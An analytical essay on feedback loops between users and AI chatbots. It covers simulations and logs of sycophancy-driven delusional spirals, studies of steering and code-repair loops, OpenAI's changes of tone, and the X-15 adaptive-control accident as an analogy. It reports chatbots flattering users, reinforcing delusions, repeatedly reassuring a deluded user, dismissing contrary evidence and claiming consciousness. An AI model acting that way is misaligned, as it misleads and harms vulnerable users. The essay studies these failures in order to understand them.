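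A short calculation with the model's settings shows that false certainty can sustain itself when more than one reply in six, or about 17 percent, is sycophantic. At that rate, for a user who is almost sure of the false answer, the sycophantic replies, which all support her, balance the impartial ones, which favour the truth by 60 to 40. Below that rate, a spiral can still happen by chance, but later replies would tend to correct it. At a rate of 50 percent, replies tend to push her further towards the false answer once her confidence in it passes 60 percent.

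Making the chatbot truthful helps but doesn't prevent delusional spirals. A truthful sycophant can report only facts it has drawn, but it can choose which of its two facts to report. Each fact has a 40 percent chance of supporting the false answer, so at least one of the two will support it 64 percent of the time. Requiring truthfulness raises the sycophancy rate at which false certainty sustains itself from 17 percent to about 42 percent. In the simulations, truthful sycophants caused fewer spirals, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot did, even when only 10 percent of their replies were sycophantic.

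Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put leading models' sycophancy rates at 50 to 70 percent, above both thresholds. Newer models may have lower rates, and rates measured on test questions may not match those in long personal conversations.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found a similar problem with real people who were trying to work out a rule for number sequences. The chatbot gave some of them valid examples that fitted their guess, so they never saw numbers that contradicted it. Others saw random examples of the true rule, which did include such numbers. True examples can therefore make someone too confident if they are chosen to agree with that person's guess.

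Warning the user helps more. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knew how the sycophantic strategy worked and estimated from the replies how often the chatbot was using it. Catastrophic spirals happened in at most 1 or 2 percent of conversations. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10 and 50 percent. At 60 percent and above they became less common, because the user could more easily detect the sycophancy.

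A sycophantic assistant that told only the truth was more dangerous to the informed user than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because sycophancy is harder to detect when every statement is true.

Real users can also keep spiralling after they come to suspect their chatbot of sycophancy. This happened to Eugene Torres, the accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, a Toronto man who believed he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery.

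Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, so the percentages aren't predictions of how many real users will spiral. The simulations do show that a spiral can happen without irrationality or delay. In them, the user reasons correctly from her assumptions, and the chatbot always responds to the opinion she has just voiced.

### What happens when someone pushes back?

In these simulations, the chatbot never deliberately argues against the user, and Mehta and colleagues did not model its corrections separately. If real conversations contain enough disagreement, they might behave more like a correcting loop, in which case delay would matter.

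Some chatbots push back. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), people assessed how different models responded to delusional users. One assessor reported that GPT-5 "consistently challenged the user's inaccurate claims", but often after a short statement that seemed to validate them. Another found that GPT-5 redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Assessors said GPT-4o became more sycophantic and claimed to be conscious. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows that the amount of pushback depends on the chatbot.

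When a chatbot argues against a belief, the loop is correcting if the user becomes less confident, but reinforcing if the user defends the belief and becomes more confident. *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks* (2009) states the general rule that a loop is correcting only if it contains an odd number of opposing influences. Two parties who always push against each other therefore form a reinforcing loop. This could easily happen with delusions, since Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting them is often ineffective.

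Doubt can also come from the user. Brooks repeatedly asked for confirmation, including the question "You're not just hyping me up, right". According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, the chatbot reassured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real. It opposed his doubt instead of his delusion, as we would expect near a delusional resting state, where small disturbances die out.

Sycophancy does not fully explain that reassurance. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who voices doubt gets support for the doubt. This fits complaints in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) that ChatGPT accepts users' corrections, right or wrong. Brooks's chatbot may have been staying consistent with what it had already told him. But his question also invited a reassuring answer, so it may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. Moore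 and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a delusion, which is harder to explain as agreement with a doubting user.

If pushback does work, its timing matters. Suppose a belief would grow by 10 percent a round without it, and each round the pushback removes some multiple of what the belief was d rounds ago:

next x = 1.1 × (current x) − strength × (x from d rounds ago)

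| How late the pushback is | Strength needed to stop the growth | Strength at which growing swings begin |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 round | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 rounds | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 10 rounds or more | no strength works | no strength works |

When pushback isn't delayed, almost any reasonable amount stabilises the belief. With a delay of five rounds, only a fairly narrow range of strengths works, and with ten rounds, none does. Weak pushback leaves the belief growing, and strong pushback makes it oscillate.

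A chatbot's own corrections are unlikely to have this problem, because it responds to the user's latest message. Even if its corrections came one round late, each would have to remove the whole error to cause a lasting swing, and people rarely change their minds that much in one exchange. A friend or doctor who first hears about the belief weeks later is in a more difficult position.

Late intervention can still work because real beliefs eventually level off instead of growing by 10 percent every round. Strong outside evidence can then move the person out of the delusional state, as in Ghosh and colleagues' model. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks broke free of his delusion after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not taken part in the earlier conversations, so it had no earlier endorsements to stay consistent with. This is only one case, and Brooks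 was already having doubts, but it is the kind of recovery we would expect if beliefs have two resting states.

So with pushback, a belief could in principle oscillate, but the documented spirals don't look like oscillations. In most of them, pushback was missing or weak, or the chatbot explained the doubt away.

### Why runaways in aircraft are different

The few non-oscillating aviation failures that the National Research Council identified have different causes from delusional spirals, so they may not offer better lessons about them than PIOs do.

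In the Gripen, Tornado and Nagoya events, the pilot tried to correct the aircraft's motion but couldn't do so effectively. A user in a delusional spiral has almost the opposite problem, because the chatbot goes along with them too easily. Giving the user more control over the chatbot could make a spiral worse, even though more control over the aircraft might have prevented some of these events.

A sycophantic conversation is more like the Gripen's naturally unstable airframe without its flight computer than like the accident as a whole. The accident combined a reinforcing loop in the airframe with a correcting loop in the flight computer that became too slow, as in the bottom row of the pushback table. A sycophantic conversation needs something that opposes small errors before they grow.

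## Where could people and assistants overcorrect back and forth?

Oscillation like that between a pilot and an aircraft requires repeated corrections towards a target, and those corrections must come late. Three situations involving AI assistants meet the first condition: a user asks a chatbot to change the style of its replies, a coding program repeatedly repairs its own work, and a company changes its chatbot's manner in response to complaints.

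The company is the most likely of the three to oscillate, because its information about users can be out of date by the time it acts. A user in a chat sees each result immediately, so a lasting oscillation is unlikely there. But there is little evidence for any of this. Nobody seems to have measured a series of corrections by real users, and the evidence that the company oscillates comes from about a dozen announcements.

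### The smallest model with a delay

Suppose a chatbot's reply is 100 words too long and the user asks for a shorter one. Each step removes a share g of the current error:

next error = current error − g × current error

If g is 1, a single step removes the whole error. If g is 1.5, the next reply is 50 words too short and the one after that is 25 words too long. The error dies away for any g between 0 and 2. At 2, each correction produces an equal error in the other direction, and above 2 the swings grow.

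Now suppose the person making the corrections sees each error one step late:

next error = current error − g × previous error

With the delay, the limit falls from 2 to 1. A correction of exactly the right size, which was ideal without the delay, now makes the error swing back and forth forever. If the text starts 100 words too long, the errors are 100, 100, 0, −100, −100 and 0, and then the six-step cycle repeats. The error lasts for two steps before the first correction takes effect, so the person sees it twice and corrects it twice.

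In *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map*, Bartha, Garab and Krisztin (2012) study the same limits in a model of animal populations where crowding slows growth. They prove that with one generation's delay, the population settles from any starting size if the equivalent of g is at most 1. So in this model, delay alone doesn't produce a cliff like the one from rate limiting.

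Longer delays lower the limit further. *Optimality and sustainability of delayed impulsive harvesting* (2022) gives the general formula. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the stricter condition for avoiding overshoot altogether.

| How late the information is | Largest g without overshoot | g at which the swing never dies away | Length of that swing |
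|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 step | 0.25 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 steps | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 steps |
| 5 steps | 0.07 | 0.285 | 22 steps |

Someone who sees errors one step late can remove at most a quarter of the error at a time without overshooting. Removing half is not much worse, since it overshoots by a quarter of the original error and then settles.

### Asking for a shorter reply

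A user normally reads the latest reply before asking for a change, so the no-delay row applies. When the user asks for exactly the right change, the swings grow only if the assistant makes more than twice that change every time.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured steerability, or how precisely models follow such requests. They asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts and fiction. Each of the 2,048 requests asked for changes to three of four properties: length, formality, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary. The requests used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. They scored the results with formulas.

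The typical error in the size of the change was 67 percent of what the user had asked for with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 46 percent with the 70B version, about nine times as large. If all of that error were overshoot, g would be 1.67 for the small model and 1.46 for the large one. Both are below 2, so the user would eventually get the change they wanted. Bringing the error below a tenth of its original size would take about six requests with the small model and about three with the large one.

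Some of the error was undershoot, which the study's measure doesn't separate from overshoot. In a smaller test, the 8B model returned the original text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases. The reported errors are also typical ones, and the worst replies may have overshot by much more. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, are now old. Each test was a single request, so the study can't show what users do after an overshoot.

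Side effects may be a bigger nuisance than overshoot. When Chang and colleagues asked models for text that was harder to read, the models tended to make it more formal too. With Llama 3.3 70B, the unrequested change was typically about as large as the requested one. It was 0.72 times the total distance the text moved, and the two changes combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is that total.

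A user can go back and forth without overshooting if changing one quality of the text also changes another. Suppose changing either difficulty or formality also changes the other by half as much. The user asks for harder text and gets text that is too formal. Asking for less formal text then makes it easier, which undoes a quarter of the first change. The remaining error shrinks with each pair of requests, but if the side effect were as large as the requested change, the user would never get both right.

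The figure of 0.72 covers several qualities at once, so any particular pair is not necessarily linked this closely. In the smaller test, which involved only difficulty and formality and asked for one change at a time, side effects averaged 0.15 for the 8B model. That figure was low partly because the model often returned texts unchanged, but the average was still only 0.16 after further training stopped this. The same training cut the average error in the size of the change from 99 percent to 29 percent.

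The effect of a request can also fade. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested voice assistants by asking them to sound angry and then, one turn later, sad. GPT-4o sounded sad in 82 percent of its replies right after the change, but in only 40 percent two replies later. Google's Gemini Live held the new style better. A user who repeats the request more forcefully after the assistant slips back to the old style could cause an overshoot, though the slip itself isn't one.

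An assistant revising text towards a fixed aim seems to settle. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each for clarity and concision. At the least random setting, every abstract reached a version that the model left unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. The first revision altered about 6 percent of the text and the last about 0.03 percent. If the model had been switching between two clearly different versions, the late revisions would have stayed large. The experiment did not test what happens when the aim changes along the way, as it might with a real user.

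Users correct facts as well as style, often by asking whether the assistant is sure. An assistant that gives in too easily could flip between answers. Making it more stubborn could prevent this but also make it less likely to fix real mistakes, a trade-off similar to the one a pilot faces when lowering the gain. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), an adjustment inside a small model, Qwen3-4B, stopped it from abandoning right answers when challenged, which it had done 6.1 percent of the time. But its rate of correcting wrong answers also fell, from 13.8 percent to 1.5 percent, and its overall accuracy didn't change.

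### Repairs that undo each other

Programs that repair code in a loop are easier to study than users, because researchers can save and test every version. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 runs in which a model wrote code to set up cloud services. An automatic checker listed security problems, and the model rewrote the code, up to five times.

Agyekum and Santos report that 28.5 percent of runs contained a check that flipped back and forth, such as from pass to fail and back to pass. Any such check must go from pass to fail at some point, yet they found that change between consecutive versions in only 13.8 percent of runs. Versions that the checker couldn't process might explain part of the gap. If the 28.5 percent figure is right, it would be strong evidence of repairs undoing each other.

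Even the 13.8 percent is probably too high. One check can apply to several parts of the code, and the looser count includes cases where some parts passed and others failed. Checks clearly passed and then clearly failed in only 3.3 percent of runs. Of these 282 failures, 44 percent later returned to passing, so checks clearly passed, failed and passed again in at most about 2 percent of runs. This strict count can miss real damage to one part of the code, so the true figure could be higher.

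The average share of checks passed rose from 73 percent to 83 percent by the third repair and then hardly changed. Edits that broke something averaged 140 changed lines, compared with 54 for the others. We would expect this if high gain caused the breakage, but harder problems may both need larger edits and be easier to get wrong.

Side effects of the models' changes probably caused these reversals. Delay can't explain them, because the checker reports on the latest version. The three checks that flipped most often all concerned access permissions, and Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models cycled between versions that each satisfied a different set of checks. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which date from around the end of 2024, in a simple loop with a checker. A current coding agent, which can run tests and review its own changes, might do much better.

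A model that sees only the current code can't tell when it is about to undo an earlier repair. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studied this situation by having models search the same code for bugs until they found no more. Under fairly standard settings, the models could damage working code at a significantly higher rate than they repaired broken code. If these rates were fixed chances per round and the model never stopped, more than half of the programs would be broken at any time, and each would switch between working and broken at irregular intervals. This switching would be random rather than an oscillation, because nothing would make repairs follow damage on a regular schedule.

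Results also vary by agent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that each needed edits in several places. On average, Claude Code and Codex reduced the number of failing tests, while Qwen Code and Gemini-CLI increased it. None of these studies shows swings that grow.

### OpenAI's changes of tone

A change to a popular chatbot's manner reaches a great many people at once, and the developer learns what they think only afterwards. OpenAI has published enough about its changes for readers to roughly follow the sequence.

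OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One likely cause was that OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

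Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' feedback. So the episode began as a reinforcing loop, in which users rewarded agreement and training produced more of it. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the next day OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

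GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and this time users found the chatbot too cold. OpenAI executive Nick Turley called the original version "just very to the point", Dataconomy reports. On 15 August OpenAI announced a warmer version that would use phrases like "good question". Its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that some users disliked the new version too.

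The next version, GPT-5.1, was warmer by default. OpenAI explained in *GPT‑5.1* that users wanted a chatbot that was enjoyable to talk to. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) notes that users had by then "openly rebelled" against personality changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are the source for most of the 2026 changes, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) is the source for the one on 5 May.

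| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o becomes too agreeable | warmer |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier GPT-4o | cooler |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 arrives and seems too formal | cooler |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes "warmer and friendlier" | warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer by default | warmer |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | warmer |
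| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded" | cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats | unclear |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | unclear |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant is more personal but uses fewer emoji | unclear |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural, with fewer long or bulleted replies | unclear |

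From then until 18 August 2026, OpenAI lists no further change to the default tone, though it revised its guidance on how models should handle false premises.

### An oscillation or separate decisions?

Seven of the changes in the table have a fairly clear direction, and the direction reverses three times. That looks a little like an oscillation, but seven coin tosses would also switch between heads and tails three times on average. If OpenAI were acting one step late, at the limit of stability, each full swing would take six changes, so all eleven changes in the table would cover less than two swings.

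Some reversals also have simpler explanations. Withdrawing the April update undid a mistake without overshooting. In February 2026, OpenAI restored a ChatGPT thinking-time setting that it had accidentally lowered in January. The clearest quick reversal is in GPT-5.2 Instant, which became more conversational on 22 January 2026 and more measured on 10 February. But OpenAI doesn't say that the second change was a response to the first, and a chatbot can be both conversational and measured.

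Warmth also differs from flattery. If OpenAI's tests were accurate, and the August update added warmth without adding flattery, then the update didn't reverse the April correction. The company may have been learning to adjust the two qualities separately, which would look like an oscillation to anyone who tracked only how friendly the chatbot sounded.

The delay may also be too short. OpenAI fully withdrew the April update about four days after fully releasing it, while the changes in the table are about 40 days apart on average. If feedback on each version arrives before the company decides on the next one, the no-delay limit applies, and the company would have to correct by twice the necessary amount every time to keep a swing going.

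Training a new model takes longer than restoring an old one, so a new model's tone could reflect complaints that no longer apply. GPT-5 is the best candidate for this kind of overcorrection. OpenAI had already removed the flattery by withdrawing the April update. If OpenAI also made GPT-5 plainer because of the same complaints, it corrected the same error twice, as in the one-step-late model. The order of events fits, but OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement of the warmer version why GPT-5 had been so formal.

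One of OpenAI's remedies could lengthen the delay. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should be a better guide than a thumbs-up, since a flattering reply may please someone only briefly. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, so OpenAI would have to wait longer between corrections or make smaller ones to keep the risk of overshooting from rising.

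Complaints can also mislead a company about how far it is from the target. OpenAI acknowledges that people like different styles, so even a tone that suited the average user perfectly would seem cold to some people and gushing to others. After a change, the people who preferred the old version have the most reason to complain. A company that responded to the loudest complaints could go back and forth between tones indefinitely, even with no delay. Letting users choose their own tone, as OpenAI increasingly does, should reduce this problem.

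To tell an oscillation from a series of separate decisions, researchers would need to ask every version of the chatbot the same questions and score the replies for warmth and flattery on one scale. They would also need to know when OpenAI collected the feedback behind each change and when it decided to make that change. The clearest sign of late correction would be a company that kept making its chatbot less warm after complaints about flattery had stopped. The same thing happens in the six-step cycle each time the error reaches zero and the next correction pushes it past zero.

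Outsiders can't reconstruct much of this from the release notes, which leave out the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025 and the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant. Several of the older models are also no longer available in ChatGPT. Saved conversations could fill some of the gaps, starting with emoji, which are easy to count. OpenAI made GPT-4o use more emoji in January 2025, early testers of its March update noticed fewer, and GPT-5.5 Instant cut back on them again in May 2026. Counting the emoji per reply each week would show whether those changes overshot and whether later ones were smaller.

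## What changes when the machine adapts too?

Calculations of stability limits normally assume that the pilot and the aircraft each respond the same way throughout an oscillation. Pilots often don't, and neither do aircraft whose flight control systems adjust their own gain in flight. Chatbots also change in response to their users, within a conversation and sometimes between conversations.

Adaptation within a conversation mainly changes the gain. Memory adds a slower loop around the conversation. Aviation evidence suggests that either could cause trouble if the adaptation relies on a signal that the loop has distorted, as happened in a fatal accident in 1967.

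### Why the usual calculations stop working

Linear analysis can fail even without adaptation. In *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, Klyde and Mitchell applied linear tests to the X-15's 1959 landing oscillation. The aircraft passed every test for pilot-induced oscillation. The linear calculation predicted instability at 5.31 radians per second, but the real oscillation ran at about 3.3, with the tail moving at its top speed. Engineers can allow for this because the top speed is a known, fixed number, but an adaptive controller's gain depends on everything that has happened in the flight so far, including what the pilot did.

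Even if every gain the controller could choose is stable on its own, the system can become unstable when the controller switches between them. Suppose an aircraft has errors in pitch and roll, and its controller has two settings. Setting A removes the pitch error but turns each degree of roll error into two degrees of pitch error. Setting B does the reverse. Under either setting alone, all the error is gone within two steps. But if the controller alternates between them, one degree of roll error becomes two of pitch, then four of roll, then eight of pitch.

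The errors would die out if the controller kept each setting for at least two steps. Ordinary analysis is therefore still a good guide when adaptation is much slower than the loop it adjusts.

Two parties who both adapt can also overcorrect together. Suppose an aircraft's response drops to a quarter of what it should be. The pilot makes stick movements four times as large, and at the same moment the controller quadruples its gain. Either change alone would have fixed the problem. Together they make the response four times as strong as it should be, so both cut back to a quarter of their new levels, and the response is too weak again.

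If the pilot removes a share a of the error at each step and the controller a share b, measured on a logarithmic scale, then:

next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

The limit on a + b is the same as for one person making corrections, but now two parties share it, and the size of each one's corrections may be hidden from the other. If their information is one step late, a pilot and a controller that each correct for half the error would make it oscillate forever.

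### How the X-15 set its own gain

The X-15 flew from thick air near the ground to above 350,000 feet, where control surfaces have almost no air to push against. A gain that suits one height is far too weak or too strong at another. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot could select the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that adjusted its gains automatically.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the system worked. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The system compared the aircraft's actual rotation with the response its designers wanted, and moved the tail to reduce the difference. It raised the gain until a small, fast oscillation appeared, a sign that the loop was on the verge of instability. A "gain changer" measured this oscillation and, if it exceeded a preset size, lowered the gain. The system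 therefore needed a slight oscillation to find the highest gain it could use.

This usually worked well. The aircraft made 65 flights with the system, and it damped unwanted motion during re-entry better than the fixed-gain X-15s did. In a simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that it was unflyable without assistance, but it still handled acceptably with the adaptive system.

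The system also deprived pilots of some information. Lowering the landing gear normally upsets an aircraft's balance slightly, so the pilot can tell that the lever has worked. The MH-96 cancelled such changes automatically, and pilots were somewhat uncomfortable about losing these cues.

A more serious weakness was that stick movements, turbulence and electrical noise could distort the signal that the gain changer relied on. They often made it reduce the gain when the loop was not close to instability. Once, electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air.

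Large commands could cause the opposite error by saturating the electronics and masking the small oscillation, so that the gain changer raised the gain past the safe limit. The loop then became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the tail was moving at its top speed. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all of their movement. One incident began with a fairly modest pitch command and some roll at the same time.

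### The accident of November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of Major Michael Adams's seventh X-15 flight, on 15 November 1967. One minute after the X-15-3 dropped from its carrier aircraft, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and the instruments, and Adams reported them. He carried on with the planned experiments, and the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right.

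Adams had switched the main attitude instrument from its normal mode to one that pilots used only occasionally. When he later took direct control of the steering rockets, his inputs fitted the normal mode better, so he may have misread the error he was correcting.

NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams* reports that the aircraft was 15 degrees off its heading at its peak of 266,000 feet. Soon it was descending at right angles to its path. The control room had no display of heading, and the controller told Adams he was "a little bit high" but in "real good shape". Thirty-six seconds later, Adams reported he was in a spin.

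The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive, but with a good chance of pulling out. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to swing the tail back and forth at its top speed of 26 degrees per second. The gain needed to fall as the air got thicker, but the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing it. The aircraft pitched more and more violently, reached more than 15 g, and broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

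The final oscillation ran between the controller and the aircraft, so it was probably not a PIO in the strict sense. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concludes that the accelerations had incapacitated Adams.

### What is still disputed

Investigators agree that the adaptive system contributed to the break-up. They disagree about why the aircraft got into a spin in the first place.

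The original accident board thought Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. According to NASA's biography, the cockpit instruments were working accurately. Barshi and colleagues put much more weight on the electrical fault. They conclude that Adams had no reliable control while it lasted and very likely couldn't recognise the control problems. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the first malfunctions appeared.

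Accounts of the break-up differ too. Barshi and colleagues say that the oscillating control surfaces produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. According to NASA's 1971 report, the loss of damping and control let the motions left over from the spin continue until the forces were too great. The adaptive system is at fault in both accounts, but in NASA's it failed to stop a dangerous motion rather than creating one. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams was supposed to switch the system off when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but the evidence indicates that he forgot.

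Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, tried to reproduce the accident in a simulation. They assumed that the electrical fault had made one of the two tail surfaces 80 percent less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and spun, and its adaptive gains oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

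The simulation shows that a sudden loss of control on one side could have led to much of what happened, but not that it did. It used an automatic controller in place of the pilot, so it could not test whether a misread instrument was to blame. When Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered. That result is evidence against the MH-96's design more than against adaptive control in general.

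### Mathematics for two learners

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few people have flown with such systems, however, so this record is weak evidence that they are safe. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (Habboush and Yildiz, 2022) notes that adaptive controllers are still uncommon where a human pilot is in the loop, partly because flight tests have shown bad interactions between pilot and controller.

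To predict these interactions, engineers need a model of a pilot who adapts. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) model a pilot who doesn't know exactly how the aircraft responds. The pilot predicts where the aircraft will be one reaction time ahead, acts on that prediction, and uses the remaining error to adjust how they respond. The goal is for the pilot and aircraft together to behave like the crossover model. Tohidi and Yildiz prove that if the pilot's delay is below some maximum, the difference from that ideal behaviour shrinks to zero.

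Habboush and Yildiz add a controller that also adapts. It adjusts its gains to make the aircraft follow a desired response, while the pilot adjusts to the controller and aircraft together. On its own, the controller eventually makes the aircraft follow that response as long as the pilot's commands stay within limits, which they do because the stick can move only so far.

When both adapt, there is again a maximum delay, but the theorem guarantees only that the errors stay bounded, not that they disappear. A steady oscillation is also bounded, so this doesn't rule out a PIO. The theorem gives no figure for the maximum delay, and it assumes a well-trained pilot who knows their own delay. Adams was far from fitting that assumption, flying with warning lights on and an instrument in an unfamiliar mode.

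Another approach is to give the person and the machine different things to adjust. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2020), Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy describe a scheme where an adaptive autopilot makes the fast corrections. The pilot monitors how close the control surfaces are to their limits and, after a failure, gives the autopilot two numbers to help it adapt. In simulations with an airline pilot and several students, schemes based on monitoring these limits reduced tracking errors.

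### When people and machines learn together

An experiment in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) tested how the machine's speed of learning affects the result. Twenty people each played a simple game with a machine. The person chose an action h and the machine an action m, and each had its own cost to keep low. The machine's cost was lowest when m equalled h, and at each step it closed a share α of the gap:

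next m = m + α × (h − m)

The researchers tested seven values of α, the machine's adaptation rate, twice each in random order. At a rate of 0.003, the machine would need about 230 steps to close half the gap. At a rate of 1, it matched the person immediately.

The speed of the machine's learning changed where the person and the machine settled. With the slowest machine, people ended up near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own action. With the fastest, they ended up near the point that is best for a person who leads, knowing that the machine will follow.

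The game used simple numerical actions, so it provides little evidence about complex tasks. But it suggests that a chatbot that adapts quickly could let the user lead the conversation towards whatever they want. This is more helpful when the user wants a clearer report than when they want agreement.

Brain–machine interfaces are a more practical example. They translate brain activity into the movement of, say, a cursor, and the user's brain and the software adapt at the same time. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review, reports that models of this joint learning can become unstable if the two learning rates are poorly matched. Fully retraining the software every day disrupts the user's learning, whereas occasional adjustments let users develop skill much as they would with fixed software.

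Matching the machine's learning rate to the user's may not be very difficult. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* simulated users controlling a device by moving their bodies. A fairly broad range of learning rates for the machine worked well for a given user, and pairs that adapted together settled faster. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* describes a proposal to reduce the machine's learning rate over time, so that the machine changes less as the user becomes skilled.

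The person and the machine can also take turns adapting. *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2025) demonstrates a system in which a person uses a joystick to balance a simulated pendulum while an AI model suggests movements. The person then corrects the model, which takes about 30 seconds to retrain before it tries again. The model doesn't change while the person is learning from it, so the two can't correct the same error at the same moment. One person's oscillations became smaller with the model's help, but this was a demonstration without group results.

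### Three ways a chatbot adapts

Within a conversation, the language model stays the same, but its replies change because each turn adds text to its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. With *memory*, the software also carries information from one conversation to the next, for example by adding a summary of earlier chats. Retraining changes the model itself, usually for many users at once, as with OpenAI's changes of tone.

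A chatbot can adapt as fast as the conversation moves, so we can't treat its behaviour as fixed when we analyse the loop. Mehta and colleagues' model of the chat logs accounts for this by including the chatbot's influence on itself.

We can use their estimates to see how this changes the gain. Early in a typical conversation, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot endorses a delusion by 14 percentage points, from about 7 to 21 percent. If the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages have already multiplied the odds by seven, a level that a quarter of the chatbots' messages exceeded, the chance starts at about 35 percent. The same message from the user then raises it by 30 points, roughly twice as much as before, to about 65 percent.

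This is the best evidence in the logs that a long conversation can make a chatbot more agreeable, but the subject of the conversation could explain some of the pattern, since a chat about a sentient AI invites endorsements both early and late. The estimates are also based on what the chatbot had written earlier, not on the length of the conversation. To separate these factors, researchers could ask a model the same question after no conversation, after a long neutral one, and after an equally long one where it had agreed with the user throughout.

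### A five-day trial of memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's memory affects users. The researchers analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a version that kept no information between sessions, one that received a summary of the earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

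People noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to how they felt about the chatbot. On average, their sense of closeness rose by 0.15 points per session. Memory added only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. Personalisation also didn't make people more likely to accept the chatbot's impossible suggestions.

Some results suggested that memory changed what people did. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and by about 0.25 with memory. In a test after the final session, people in the memory group also accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often. These results were exploratory and were among many comparisons, so they need repeating. The groups did not differ in how much people said they had shared.

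Effects with other causes could easily be wrongly attributed to memory. After the first session, people with the memory version were less inclined to take its advice, even though it had no memories yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions on how to personalise replies may have caused this.

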